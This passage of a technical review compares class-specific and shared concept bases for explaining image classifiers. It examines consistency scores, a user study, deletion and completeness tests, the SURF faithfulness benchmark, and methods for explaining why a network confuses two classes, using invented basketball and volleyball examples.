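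1. Select the test images that activate the concept most strongly, and scale their activations to add up to 1. Call the result *S*(*I*) for image *I*.
2. In each image, scale the concept's map so that its pixels also add up to 1.
3. Compute DINOv2's features for every pixel, with the help of a network that sharpens its coarse output, and subtract the average feature of the whole dataset. Then average the features within the image, weighted by the map. This gives one vector *e*(*I*), which describes what the concept marks there.
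4. Compare every pair of different images: consistency = Σ *S*(*I*) *S*(*J*) cos(*e*(*I*), *e*(*J*)).
5. Subtract the consistency of a "random concept", which has a random map on every image.

A basis's C²-score is the average over its concepts. The cosines are high if a concept marks a wheel in every photograph, because the vectors are similar, and low if it marks a wheel, a face and a patch of sky in different photographs.

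The last step, subtracting the random concept's score, matters when comparing class-specific and shared concepts. Photographs of one class already look alike, so even random maps pick out similar things. A random concept had a consistency of about 0.40 within a single class, averaged over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.0005 across the whole dataset. If a class-specific concept has a raw consistency of 0.60 and a shared one has 0.45, subtraction lowers the first to 0.20 and leaves the second at about 0.45, so the shared concept scores higher.

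Subtracting the baseline also lowers the highest score a class-specific concept can reach. With a baseline of 0.40, even a perfectly consistent one can't score above 0.60, while a shared concept can come close to 1. Dividing the result by 1 minus the baseline would correct for this. Under the published formula, a class-specific concept with a raw consistency of 0.70 scores 0.30, below the shared concept's 0.45. With the correction, it would score 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, above the shared concept's 0.45. Some of a shared basis's lead may therefore come from the formula.

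FaCT's concepts were much more consistent than the individual channels of the B-cos networks it is built on. A channel is one of the numbers in an activation, treated here as a concept of its own.

| Network and layer | FaCT | B-cos channels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet-121, third of four blocks | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-34 trained on birds, third block | 0.37 | 0.24 |
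| ResNet-34 trained on birds, last block | 0.58 | 0.32 |

For the last block of ResNet-50, the paper also charts the distribution of scores for concepts from CRAFT and from CRP, a method that uses the channels of an ordinary network. FaCT's concepts are more consistent than those of both methods.

The comparison with CRAFT doesn't isolate the effect of sharing concepts. CRAFT and CRP used a standard ResNet-50, while FaCT used a B-cos version. CRAFT had only 16 concepts per class instead of its usual 25. Its maps were enlarged grids of coefficients, which tend to spill over the edges of an object, so the C²-score includes features of whatever lies next to it. FaCT's maps come from exact pixel contributions. The score therefore depends on how the map is made as well as on the concept. A better test would run CRAFT's factorization on the same B-cos network and draw both methods' maps in the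 same way.

The score is also limited because it only compares existing photographs. If a concept's top images all show red birds on branches, DINOv2 will rate them as consistent whether the concept responds to the red or to the branch. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. It matches SAE concepts with human annotations, then checks whether changing an attribute shifts the matching concepts in the expected direction and leaves the others unchanged. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that no single score can establish an SAE's quality, because nobody can observe the true concepts behind a network's activations. It therefore measures reconstruction, agreement with annotated concepts and spatial coherence separately.

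### What 38 people thought of the concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked people to rate how interpretable and consistent concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. They drew 100 early-layer and 100 late-layer concepts at random from FaCT's DenseNet-121 and, as a baseline, 30 B-cos channels from each of the same layers. Each question showed the ten images that activated a concept most strongly.

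Every FaCT concept appeared in two versions, with and without the maps that mark it in the images, but no volunteer saw both. This gave 460 questions, divided into ten groups of 46. Each of the 38 volunteers answered one group of questions, so about four people rated each version of a concept.

Participants found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels at both layers. Their ratings also supported the C²-score. For late-layer concepts, the score's ranking correlated positively with every participant's ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 participants. But if these rankings included the channels, some of the correlation may reflect the large gap between channels and FaCT concepts. The score could then be worse at ranking FaCT's own concepts than these figures suggest.

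The maps raised ratings on average, by about half a point for early-layer concepts. One concept for plain backgrounds gained 3 points. But the chart of this result covers only concepts that people had rated 2.5 or lower without the maps. With about four raters per version, some of those low ratings were probably due to chance, and a second group might have rated the same concepts higher even without maps. A comparison over all 200 concepts would be more convincing.

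The study did not include CRAFT, so it can't show whether people find shared concepts more readable than class-specific ones. Participants in CRAFT's study did different tasks, such as finding the odd crop out. A high rating also doesn't prove that someone understood a concept, because participants did not have to name it or predict when it would activate. Two people could both give a 5 even if one thought the concept meant "red" and the other "bird".

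### One explanation and the whole vocabulary

The C²-score and the average rating both count every concept in the sample equally, but an explanation's readability depends on which concepts appear in it. If one unreadable concept supplies 60% of a logit, the explanation is poor even if every other concept in the dictionary is clear. Weighting each concept's score by its contribution to the logit would measure readability better.

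An explanation can also be short even when the vocabulary behind it is large. FaCT and the version of CRAFT compared above both have about 16,000 concepts in total. Either method would give a short list of concepts to explain why a photograph was classified as a bus, but anyone checking what every concept means would have to go through all 16,000.

A larger vocabulary can still reduce readability if it divides concepts too finely. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that moderate dictionary sizes gave the most interpretable SAEs. This is a reason to test several sizes, but it doesn't favour either a class-specific or a shared basis.

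### Deleting concepts in order of importance

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's importance scores the same way CRAFT's designers had tested theirs, by deleting concepts in order from most to least important and measuring how quickly the class's logit fell. They used eight test images from each of 50 random ImageNet classes. They also measured how quickly overall accuracy fell, because all classes share FaCT's concepts.

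Deleting concepts in order of their FaCT contributions reduced both the logit and accuracy more steeply than ordering them by gradients or by Sobol indices, the variance-based scores that CRAFT uses. The difference was especially clear at earlier layers.

The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage, however, because estimating them takes more computation as the number of concepts grows. With 8,192 concepts, CRAFT's usual setting of *N* = 32 would take 262,208 runs of the later layers per image, so the FaCT experiment used *N* = 4, which still takes 32,776. Each index was therefore estimated from only four comparisons, and some of FaCT's lead may be due to noise in the Sobol estimates. The computation required is itself a good reason not to use Sobol indices with a large shared dictionary.

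Always-active concepts complicate the test. Deleting them caused the sudden collapse in accuracy at the second block, described earlier. If they represent the average activation, deleting them gives the later layers an input unlike anything they normally receive. The collapse shows that the network needs these concepts, but it is weak evidence about why the network chose a particular class. When the always-active concepts were protected from deletion, the contributions still ranked the remaining concepts better than the other measures did, which is stronger evidence that contributions identify the reasons for a prediction.

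The test compares importance measures on one set of concepts, so it can't show that FaCT's basis is more faithful than CRAFT's. Suppose a logit of 10 comes from five equal concepts in one basis and from fifty equal concepts in another. Deleting one concept lowers the logit by 2 in the first basis and by 0.2 in the second, although both explanations may be exactly right.

Researchers still use such tests. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks concepts by their contribution to one logit and reports two numbers:

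- Sufficiency is the share of the logit lost when only the top concepts remain, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the share lost when those concepts are removed, so higher is better.

In the bus example from the first section, wheel contributes 6 and yellow contributes 7 to a reconstructed logit of 13. Keeping only yellow loses 6/13 = 0.46 of the logit, and removing yellow loses 7/13 = 0.54. When a positive logit is a plain sum of contributions, these two numbers add up to 1, so the second adds no information. They can vary independently only if the calculation includes a constant or the concepts interact.

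In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may produce activations that no real image would cause. A nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on such activations.

This objection is strong for early layers but weaker at the last one, where deleting a concept changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. Even at the last layer, though, deletion uses only the order of the importances. Multiplying them all by ten would leave the deletion curve unchanged, but they would add up to a very different logit.

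### Completeness: how much the concepts retain

A ranking can also be correct even when the set of concepts leaves out much of what the model uses. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring how well the model could classify from the concept scores alone.

Their method scores each part of an image by how closely its activation matches each concept and sets weak matches to zero. A small network, *g*, turns the scores back into activations, and the original model's later layers classify those. Completeness is

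(accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance).

Suppose a model classifies 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, chance is 2%, and the concept scores give 68%. Completeness is then (68 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.75.

Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, and removing one concept can reduce it to zero. In an example from the paper, a model's answer depends on whether an odd or even number of independent yes-or-no features is present. Someone who knows all but one of these features can't predict the answer any better than by guessing.

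To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. For *m* concepts and completeness *η*, the importance of concept *i* is

*s*ᵢ = Σ [(*m* − |*T*| − 1)! |*T*|! / *m*!] × [*η*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *η*(*T*)]

The sum runs over every set *T* of concepts that leaves out *i*, and gives the average amount by which *i* raises completeness over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Suppose wheel alone gives a completeness of 0.5, yellow alone gives 0.3 and both give 0.9. Wheel adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.55. Yellow's is 0.35, and the two add up to 0.9.

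The method learns one set of concepts from all classes, then calculates each concept's importance to a class using only that class's images. In a test on a network that classifies 50 kinds of animal with about 90% accuracy, the method learned 70 concepts, and removing near-duplicates left 53. A grass concept was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and a concept showing an oval head with large black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels.

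The training objective directly rewards completeness, and it also rewards concepts that differ from one another and closely match their example patches. In a test with artificial images, five of 15 shapes determined the labels. People who looked at the method's example patches identified all five. With K-means, PCA and two versions of ACE, they identified between 2.8 and 3.9 on average.

High completeness means that the concept scores contain enough information to classify the images, but not that the model uses that information in the way the concept names suggest. Enough arbitrary directions, like the random words described earlier, can retain nearly all the information in an activation. Completeness also compares predictions with the true labels rather than the model's own answers. So if a model mistakes an astronaut for a shovel, concepts that lead to "astronaut" increase the completeness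 score.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare with the model's own outputs instead. They distinguish three errors:

- Completeness error is what remains when the best possible function of the concept scores predicts the output.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the original output and the output computed from the reconstructed activations.
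- Attribution error is the difference between the original output and the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a baseline.

In the bus example, the contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed logit of 13, but the original logit is 14. An exact sum can therefore explain the wrong logit, unless the model predicts from the reconstruction, as FaCT does.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the completeness error never exceeds the fidelity error, which never exceeds the reconstruction error multiplied by the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify a change. On a ResNet-50, the fidelity error just before the final layer was only about a quarter of this limit, mainly because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affect the output. Fitting a new function to the concept scores reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original final layer was already using most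 of the information in the scores.

### Surrogate Faithfulness and the random-concept check

Kumar and Ahuja object that measures such as completeness don't use the importance scores shown to the reader, so an explanation with the right concepts and absurd importances would score the same as a correct one. These measures also check only one class per image, and *g* may compute something too complicated for any reader to follow. Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), tests whether a reader could calculate the model's logits from the explanation by multiplying and adding.

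If *u*ᵧₖ is the coefficient of concept *k* in class *y*'s explanation and *α*ᵧₖ is its importance, SURF estimates the logit as

estimated logit of *y* = Σₖ *α*ᵧₖ*u*ᵧₖ

plus the final layer's constant for the class. This linear formula is the surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model, and it has no weights to train. SURF then compares the estimates with the model's logits for every class. The logit error is the average absolute difference. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences after converting the logits to probabilities, averaged over images. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

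Suppose a model gives a photograph logits of 5 for "school bus", 2 for "fire engine" and 1 for "lemon", while the explanations give 5, 4.5 and −1. The error is zero if we test only the predicted class. Over all three classes, the logit error is 1.5 and the probability error is 0.33, because the explanations give "fire engine" a much higher probability than the model does.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in Caltech-101. They started with an exact explanation, in which each class has one concept, the direction of its final-layer weight vector, and the concept's importance is the length of that vector. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally did the same to the concepts. The error from a good measure should be zero for the exact explanation and increase with each replacement. The table gives the probability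 errors.

| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's reconstruction test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Completeness, as adapted | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's test doesn't detect that the importances are random because it never uses them. The completeness test fails more badly because it rates the exact explanation much worse than a random one.

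That failure is weaker evidence about the original completeness score than it seems. Yeh and colleagues give *g* all the concept scores together, while the adapted test gives it one class's single score at a time. Even with a single score, a simple linear *g* should be able to reproduce the exact logits, because the network has far more activation numbers than classes. Training evidently did not reach that solution. An effect similar to neural collapse may explain the low error for random concepts. If each class's images lie close together, a flexible network can recognise the class from one random number. Either way, a measure with a trained component can depend on how the training went as well as on how good the explanation is.

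SURF's test with random importances also shows that reproducing the model's top prediction is weak evidence of faithfulness. The surrogate still chose the same class as the model for 97.5% of images, despite a probability error of 0.862.

### Ranking the methods

The benchmark covers seven methods, with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it includes three methods that learn from one class at a time. CDISCO finds directions by singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA. MCD represents each concept by a set of directions, and HU-MCD does the same but learns from segmented objects. The SAE has 505 concepts, five times the number of classes. "Same prediction" is how often the surrogate predicts the same class as the model.

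| Method | Concepts learned from | Logit error | Probability error | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | All classes | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | One class | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | One class | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | One class | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | One class | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | All classes | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | One class | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

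Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE would have to move almost a fifth of the probability to other classes to match the model. In their appendix, the SAE also had the lowest errors on two other networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3, but it matched only 62.4% and 72.0% of their predictions, while MCD matched 83.3% and 89.1%. On a task with facial attributes instead of classes, MCD had a lower logit error than the SAE (2.83 against 3.16).

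Adding concepts did not solve the problem. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and the SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse on at least one measure.

### Testing a one-class basis on every class

For every test image, SURF calculates each class's logit from that class's own explanation. For a photograph of a lemon, for example, it uses the school bus explanation to estimate the "school bus" logit. With 101 classes, 100 of the estimates for each image come from explanations of other classes. The logit error weights all the estimates equally, so about 99% of its weight falls on estimates for images that a one-class basis was never fitted to.

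Suppose a lemon has the activation (0, 1, 0, 2), and the model's "school bus" logit for it is 4. The bus basis can describe the lemon only as 0.3 parts yellow, which gives a logit of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and misses almost half of the true value. Kumar and Ahuja cite this mismatch as one of the main reasons for the large errors of class-specific methods.

An explanation of why the network gives bus photographs a high "school bus" score can be accurate even if it fails on photographs of lemons. But 101 such explanations can't stand in for the whole classifier, which has to give every image low scores for the wrong classes as well as a high score for the right one.

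CRAFT may also have done poorly simply because its Sobol indices are unsigned shares of variance, which were never meant as weights for calculating a logit. For the bus, the coefficients are 3 and 1 and the indices are 0.42 and 0.58, so the surrogate gives a logit of 3 × 0.42 + 1 × 0.58 = 1.84 instead of 13. Logits that are much too small make all classes look almost equally likely, which would explain why CRAFT's surrogate usually chooses the right class but has a probability error close to that of a random explanation. Random importances on exact concepts produced the same pattern.

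For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, the benchmark calculates importance from the final layer's weights, which puts it on the right scale. The ranking therefore reflects the choice of importance measure as well as the quality of the concepts. We can conclude that readers can't calculate logits from CRAFT's charts, but this test alone doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts miss what the network uses.

The SAE's first place does not show that sharing concepts helped either, because each class could draw on 505 concepts instead of five. ConceptSHAP also learned its concepts from all classes, and it came second to last. To fit the benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja had ConceptSHAP learn 100 shared concepts and kept the five most important for each class. Its importance scores are shares of completeness, so they are no more suitable as logit weights than Sobol indices.

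The benchmark did not include FaCT. SURF applies only to a model's final linear layer, while FaCT can explain earlier layers. A more direct comparison of class-specific and shared bases would use one network and one layer, calculate every concept's importance from the final layer's weights, and let each class use the same number of concepts. It would also report the error on a class's own images separately from the error on all other images.

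## Explaining why two classes are confused

When a network classifies a photograph of a basketball game as volleyball, its "volleyball" logit is higher than its "basketball" logit, so an explanation has to cover the concepts behind both. With a shared basis, comparing the two classes only requires subtracting one set of concept contributions from the other. Class-specific bases need extra steps, each of which can introduce errors.

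### Subtracting the contributions

Let *C*ₖ(*y*) be the contribution of concept *k* to the logit of class *y*. If the contributions add up to the logits, then for any two classes *a* and *b*

logit of *a* − logit of *b* = Σₖ [*C*ₖ(*a*) − *C*ₖ(*b*)]

Each term is the amount by which concept *k* favours *a* over *b* in this image. If the final layer adds a constant for each class, the difference between the constants for *a* and *b* is one more term.

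Here are invented contributions for the basketball photograph:

| Concept | Basketball | Volleyball | Volleyball minus basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Jersey | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Hoop | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Net | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

Volleyball's logit is 0.7 higher than basketball's, which makes volleyball about twice as probable. The ball and the jersey supply most of both logits, so they explain why both classes score highly. But together they account for only 0.2 of the gap, so they hardly explain why volleyball scored higher. The net adds 1.0 to the gap, and the hoop subtracts 0.5.

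If the final layer is linear, deleting the net lowers the "volleyball" logit to 5.2, and the classifier predicts basketball. Deleting the ball, the largest contributor to both logits, leaves volleyball ahead by 0.6. In FaCT, deleting one concept also changes what the others contribute, so one has to rerun the later layers to see the effect.

A concept that both classes use can still determine which class is predicted. If the ball added 3.8 to "volleyball" instead of 3.1, it would account for 0.8 of the gap between the two class scores. Sorting concepts by how much their contributions to the two classes differ is therefore better than dividing them into shared and exclusive ones.

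The table doesn't show whether the network was right to detect a net. Basketball hoops have nets too, and a map of the concept would show whether it marks the hoop's net or something else, such as a fence behind the players. The table also compares two classes on a single image, so it can't show what was unusual about that image. Suppose the hoop usually adds 2.0 to the "basketball" logit. If it had done so here, the basketball logit would have been higher, at 7.0 to 6.2, so the mistake is due as much to a half-hidden hoop as to the net. Comparing the contributions with their averages over correctly classified basketball photographs would show that the hoop contributed less than usual.

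### A real basketball photograph

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a mistake of this kind in FaCT's DenseNet-121, with the autoencoder at the last block. The model had classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, and heatmaps for the two logits did not make the reason clear. From the twelve leading concepts for each logit, they selected six to show. Four contributed to both logits: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. Of the remaining two, one contributed only to "volleyball" and one only to "basketball". The images that most strongly activate the jersey concept include players of both sports, which supports the idea that jerseys helped cause the confusion.

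The example explains why both logits were high better than it explains why the volleyball logit was higher. The two exclusive concepts are the most likely to have decided the outcome, but the automatic naming tool labelled them "volleyball" and "basketball", which only repeats the class names. The contributions of the six selected concepts also don't necessarily add up to the gap between the logits.

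The contributions in the example are percentages of each logit's total positive contributions, so subtracting them can be misleading. In the invented case, the ball makes up 55% of the "basketball" logit and 50% of the "volleyball" logit. Subtracting these percentages makes the ball look like evidence for "basketball", although it adds 0.1 more to the "volleyball" logit. The subtraction has to use the original logit units.

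For comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CRAFT to the same photograph, producing one list of concepts for each class, with a Sobol index for each concept. The concepts were easy to recognise, but the floor appeared as a separate entry in each list. A reader can guess that the two entries correspond, but can't tell which class the floor helped more. Subtracting the Sobol indices wouldn't show this, because they are unsigned shares of each class's own variance.

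The comparison involves only one image and two different networks, since CRAFT was applied to a ResNet-50, whose scores may have had other causes. The example shows how the two kinds of explanation differ in form, but not which is more accurate.

### Scoring both classes with one class's concepts

A class-specific basis can also explain the logits of other classes, because the second half of the network, *h*, computes every logit from the same activation. A user can rebuild the activation from basketball's concepts and calculate what each concept adds to the "volleyball" logit.

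Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, develop this into a method for explaining the margin between two logits. They learn a CRAFT-style basis from a target class *a* and compare *a* with a rival class *b*. If *h* is a linear layer, the importance of concept *i* is

*u*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ · *q*ₐ − *w*ᵢ · *q*_b)

where *u*ᵢ is the concept's coefficient, *w*ᵢ its vector, and *q*ₐ and *q*_b the final weights of the two classes. A positive value favours the target and a negative one favours the rival. For layers where *h* isn't linear, the method uses Integrated Gradients, which raises all coefficients together from zero to their actual values and adds up each concept's effect on the margin along the way.

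The method was tried on a variant of ResNet50, with ten concepts for each class. The model often confuses the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar dog breeds. One concept learned from beagle images strongly favoured the foxhound. Another ranked high in the ordinary explanation of "beagle" but mattered much less to the choice between the breeds.

Splitting each margin into its two logits showed that several concepts raised both the "beagle" and "foxhound" logits, so their effects on the margin between them partly cancelled. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more of the same concepts raised the "beagle" logit with little effect on the "ridgeback" logit. The network therefore seems to have fewer ways of telling a beagle from a foxhound than from a ridgeback.

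Visser and colleagues also tested the rankings on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by deleting two concepts at a time. Deleting the method's top-ranked concepts changed the margin more than deleting random ones. The top-ranked concepts that favoured the rival class also had clearly more effect than those ranked highest by ordinary class importance. This test is fairly easy to pass because the method ranks concepts by their effect on the margin, which ordinary importance does not measure. At the layer they used, just before the output, a correctly calculated ranking should almost always do better.

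The method is less reliable when the target's basis lacks a concept that matters to the rival. Suppose the basketball basis contains the ball, the jersey and the hoop but nothing that resembles a net. The three concepts then put basketball ahead by 0.3, although volleyball won by 0.7. The missing 1.0 is in the part of the activation that the basis can't rebuild. A volleyball basis without a hoop overstates volleyball's lead, putting it at 1.2. CRAFT's images for "volleyball" include basketball photographs that the network mistook for volleyball, but there may be too few of them for NMF to find a hoop concept.

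Using each class's own basis to explain its own logit is also risky, because the two bases can have unequal reconstruction errors. If basketball's basis recovers 5.4 of its 5.5 points and volleyball's recovers only 5.1 of its 6.2, basketball is ahead by 0.3 in the explanations, although volleyball's actual logit is 0.7 higher. Confused images are especially prone to this error because their top two logits are often close. One safeguard is to calculate how much of each logit the concepts miss. Here they miss 0.1 and 1.1, and the difference of 1.0 is larger than the 0.7 gap the explanation is meant to account for.

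For the same reason, Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of their scores. In some of their deletion tests, they removed a concept's direction from the original activation instead of using the reconstruction, which keeps whatever else the basis missed.

### Matching concepts across classes

Another option is to keep the two lists and look for concepts that correspond, usually by calculating the cosine between their vectors. Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, define a concept's distinctiveness as 1 minus this cosine and ask whether classes with similar concepts are the ones a network confuses. They trained a ResNet50 and a VGG-16 to recognise the 20 most common kinds of object in COCO, where one photograph can have several labels. From each training run they kept one good and one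 poor version of the network. For the label "person", CRAFT's concepts gave these results:

| Network | Distinctiveness | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, good | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, poor | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, good | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Amjad and colleagues conclude that confusion is lower when concepts are more distinct. But the poor networks perform worse in general, so four results for one label can't show that similar concepts cause confusion.

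Comparing labels within one network is more informative. In the good ResNet50, the labels most often confused with "person" were "car" and "chair", while those with the most similar CRAFT concepts were "car" and "tennis racket". For "car", the most confused labels were "truck" and "bench", and the most similar were "handbag" and "truck". The poor ResNet50 also had one match out of two for each label. Concept similarity therefore seems to reveal only some of the confusions.

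Some matches may reflect the photographs more than the network. In COCO, 91% of the images with a backpack also contain a person, so a basis learned from backpack images is likely to include people. The concepts that Amjad and colleagues found for "tennis racket" also showed a lot of the player. Two classes could both have a "person" concept because people often appear with both objects.

Matching concepts by cosine can also pair the wrong ones. In the earlier example of neural collapse, a basketball floor was much more similar to a basketball hoop than to a volleyball floor, so this matching would miss the shared floor. One class's basis may also have a single "player" concept where the other has separate concepts for jerseys and limbs.

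Even correctly matching concepts between the two classes doesn't make their contributions comparable. A concept's coefficient depends on the other concepts in its basis, because the coefficients are fitted together to reconstruct the same activation. If volleyball's basis has a "sand" concept that accounts for part of the floor, its "floor" coefficient will be lower than basketball's for the same image. Subtracting one contribution from the other would then partly measure the difference between the bases.

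### Fitting a basis to two classes

Refitting one shared basis to the images of just the two classes avoids matching. The floor can then appear once, with a single coefficient, and its contribution to one logit can be subtracted directly from its contribution to the other.

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, also compare classes in pairs. Their method can explain why a network predicts a class, or why it predicts one class over another. They applied it to several ImageNet classifiers and to a network that marks tumours in stained tissue.

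In one test, they used an explanation of why a ResNet50 predicts a class to automatically select six image crops that the network didn't assign to that class. When they combined the six crops into one image, the network predicted the class for 710 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This is good evidence that the explanations identify features that can produce a prediction. But the test covers only explanations of single classes, so it doesn't show that the contrasts between classes are accurate.

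A basis fitted to two classes has the same weaknesses as larger shared bases. NMF may drop concepts from the class with fewer crops, and neural collapse may leave little more than one concept per class. The concepts also apply only to that pair of classes. A "floor" learned from basketball and volleyball is a different vector from a "floor" learned from basketball and handball, so comparisons involving a third class again require matching concepts between bases.

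### Comparing classes in a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck with a linear final layer, users can compare two classes before seeing any misclassified images, because the weights are the same for every image. De Santis and colleagues show this with the ImageNet classes "modem" and "radio" in M-CBM. Both classes use concepts for antennas and for ports or switches. The main difference is that indicator lights support "modem" and control knobs support "radio". The model might therefore mistake a radio for a modem if its lights are on and its knobs are out of view, and users could collect such photographs to check.

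De Santis and colleagues' other example is a photograph of a skin lesion that M-CBM wrongly classified as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The model had detected the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and they consider this detection a mistake. When they set the concept's score to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class.

The change proves that the wrong prediction depended on that score, since the final layer receives only the concept scores. It doesn't explain why the score was high, because the layers that compute it are still opaque. Choosing which concept to delete is also easier when one already knows the right answer. In practice, a dermatologist would have to notice that the nests were absent before knowing the diagnosis.

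*Discover-then-Name* includes a simpler case, in which the model classified a photograph labelled "water jug" as "lemon". The leading concepts were "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons", and the photograph does contain a prominent lemon. The prediction is arguably reasonable, since the photograph shows both objects, so the concepts helped to reveal a problem with the label. Measuring the evidence for "water jug" would also require the concepts' contributions to that class's logit.

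### Finding the smallest change that matters

Subtraction ranks concepts one at a time, but sometimes only a combination of them changes a prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for minimal sets of concepts, meaning sets in which no concept is unnecessary. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction whichever other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction.

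Canizales and colleagues use one vocabulary of concepts for all classes, which they take from CLIP's text vectors and map to the network's activations. For some photographs of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. They count how often each set of concepts occurs across a group of images. When the images are misclassified, these counts can show which concepts, if removed, would correct the mistakes.

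In the invented basketball example, removing the net changes the prediction from "volleyball". As long as the net remains, the prediction stays the same, whichever other concepts are removed.

Checking every combination would take too long with a large vocabulary, so the method assumes that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that supports this assumption, but the basketball example violates it. With only the ball present, volleyball scores 3.1 and basketball 3.0. Restoring the hoop raises basketball to 3.5, while volleyball stays at 3.1. Using this shortcut, the method would accept the ball as a sufficient reason for "volleyball", although the ball is sufficient only while the hoop is missing. The assumption is most likely to fail on confused images because they often contain evidence for both classes.

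### Evidence from many images and from users

The largest test of confusion diagnosis comes from Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, who use concepts to correct a network's mistakes:

1. They count the network's mistakes on a set of validation images and select the classes it confuses most often.
2. CRAFT extracts visual concepts, and CLIP scores how well these match phrases written by a language model. A linear classifier then learns to reproduce the network's logits for the confused classes from the phrase scores.
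3. They add up, over all the validation images, how much each phrase lowers the score of the correct class or raises the score of a wrongly predicted one.
4. They remove the most harmful phrases from the linear classifier and train the original network to imitate the result.

The largest improvement was on CIFAR-10, where one network's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 83.6%. To check whether the choice of phrases mattered, Xiong and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen phrases, using two networks and datasets of flowers, birds and aircraft. Across these six comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 0.72 points with the selected phrases and 0.30 points with random ones. The diagnosis therefore seems to help, but about two fifths of the gain doesn't depend on it. Some of that may come from training the network further on the validation images.

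The phrases can also be wrong even when removing them helps. In one example, the network confused sword lilies with bougainvillea, and the method removed "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike of plants such as the peace lily, and neither sword lilies nor bougainvillea have one. The phrase may stand for something real in the centre of the flower, but a reader who took it literally would misunderstand why the network confused the two.

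Xiong and colleagues also showed 30 paid non-experts images from confused pairs of classes and asked them to rate how well each removed concept fitted the true class, the wrong class, and both classes as a shared cue. All three average ratings were above the midpoint, and those for the true and wrong classes were almost equal. This suggests that the removed concepts describe features the classes share. But participants only rated concepts that the method had already selected, so the study doesn't show that the explanations helped them understand or predict mistakes.

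The fox test by Fel and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer because people had to predict the network's answers, but CRAFT's explanations didn't help them. In *ChannelExplorer* (2025), nine graduate students looked for confusions between ImageNet classes using a network's individual channels instead of a concept basis. The tool could narrow the search to regions of the network, but it couldn't pinpoint a faulty layer or channel.

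No published study appears to have tested whether people diagnose confusions better with a shared basis than with class-specific ones. A direct test could show two groups the same mistakes from one network. One group would see a single table of differences based on the shared concepts, and the other would see a separate list of concepts for each class. Both groups would predict on which new images the network will confuse the classes.

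## Cost and upkeep as classes are added

Explaining a single confusion takes concepts for two classes, but explaining any prediction an ImageNet classifier might make takes concepts for all 1,000, and someone has to update them when the classifier changes. At this scale, class-specific and shared bases can contain almost the same number of concepts. The work they require differs mainly in how people fit, score and replace those concepts.

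### The bill for 1,000 classes

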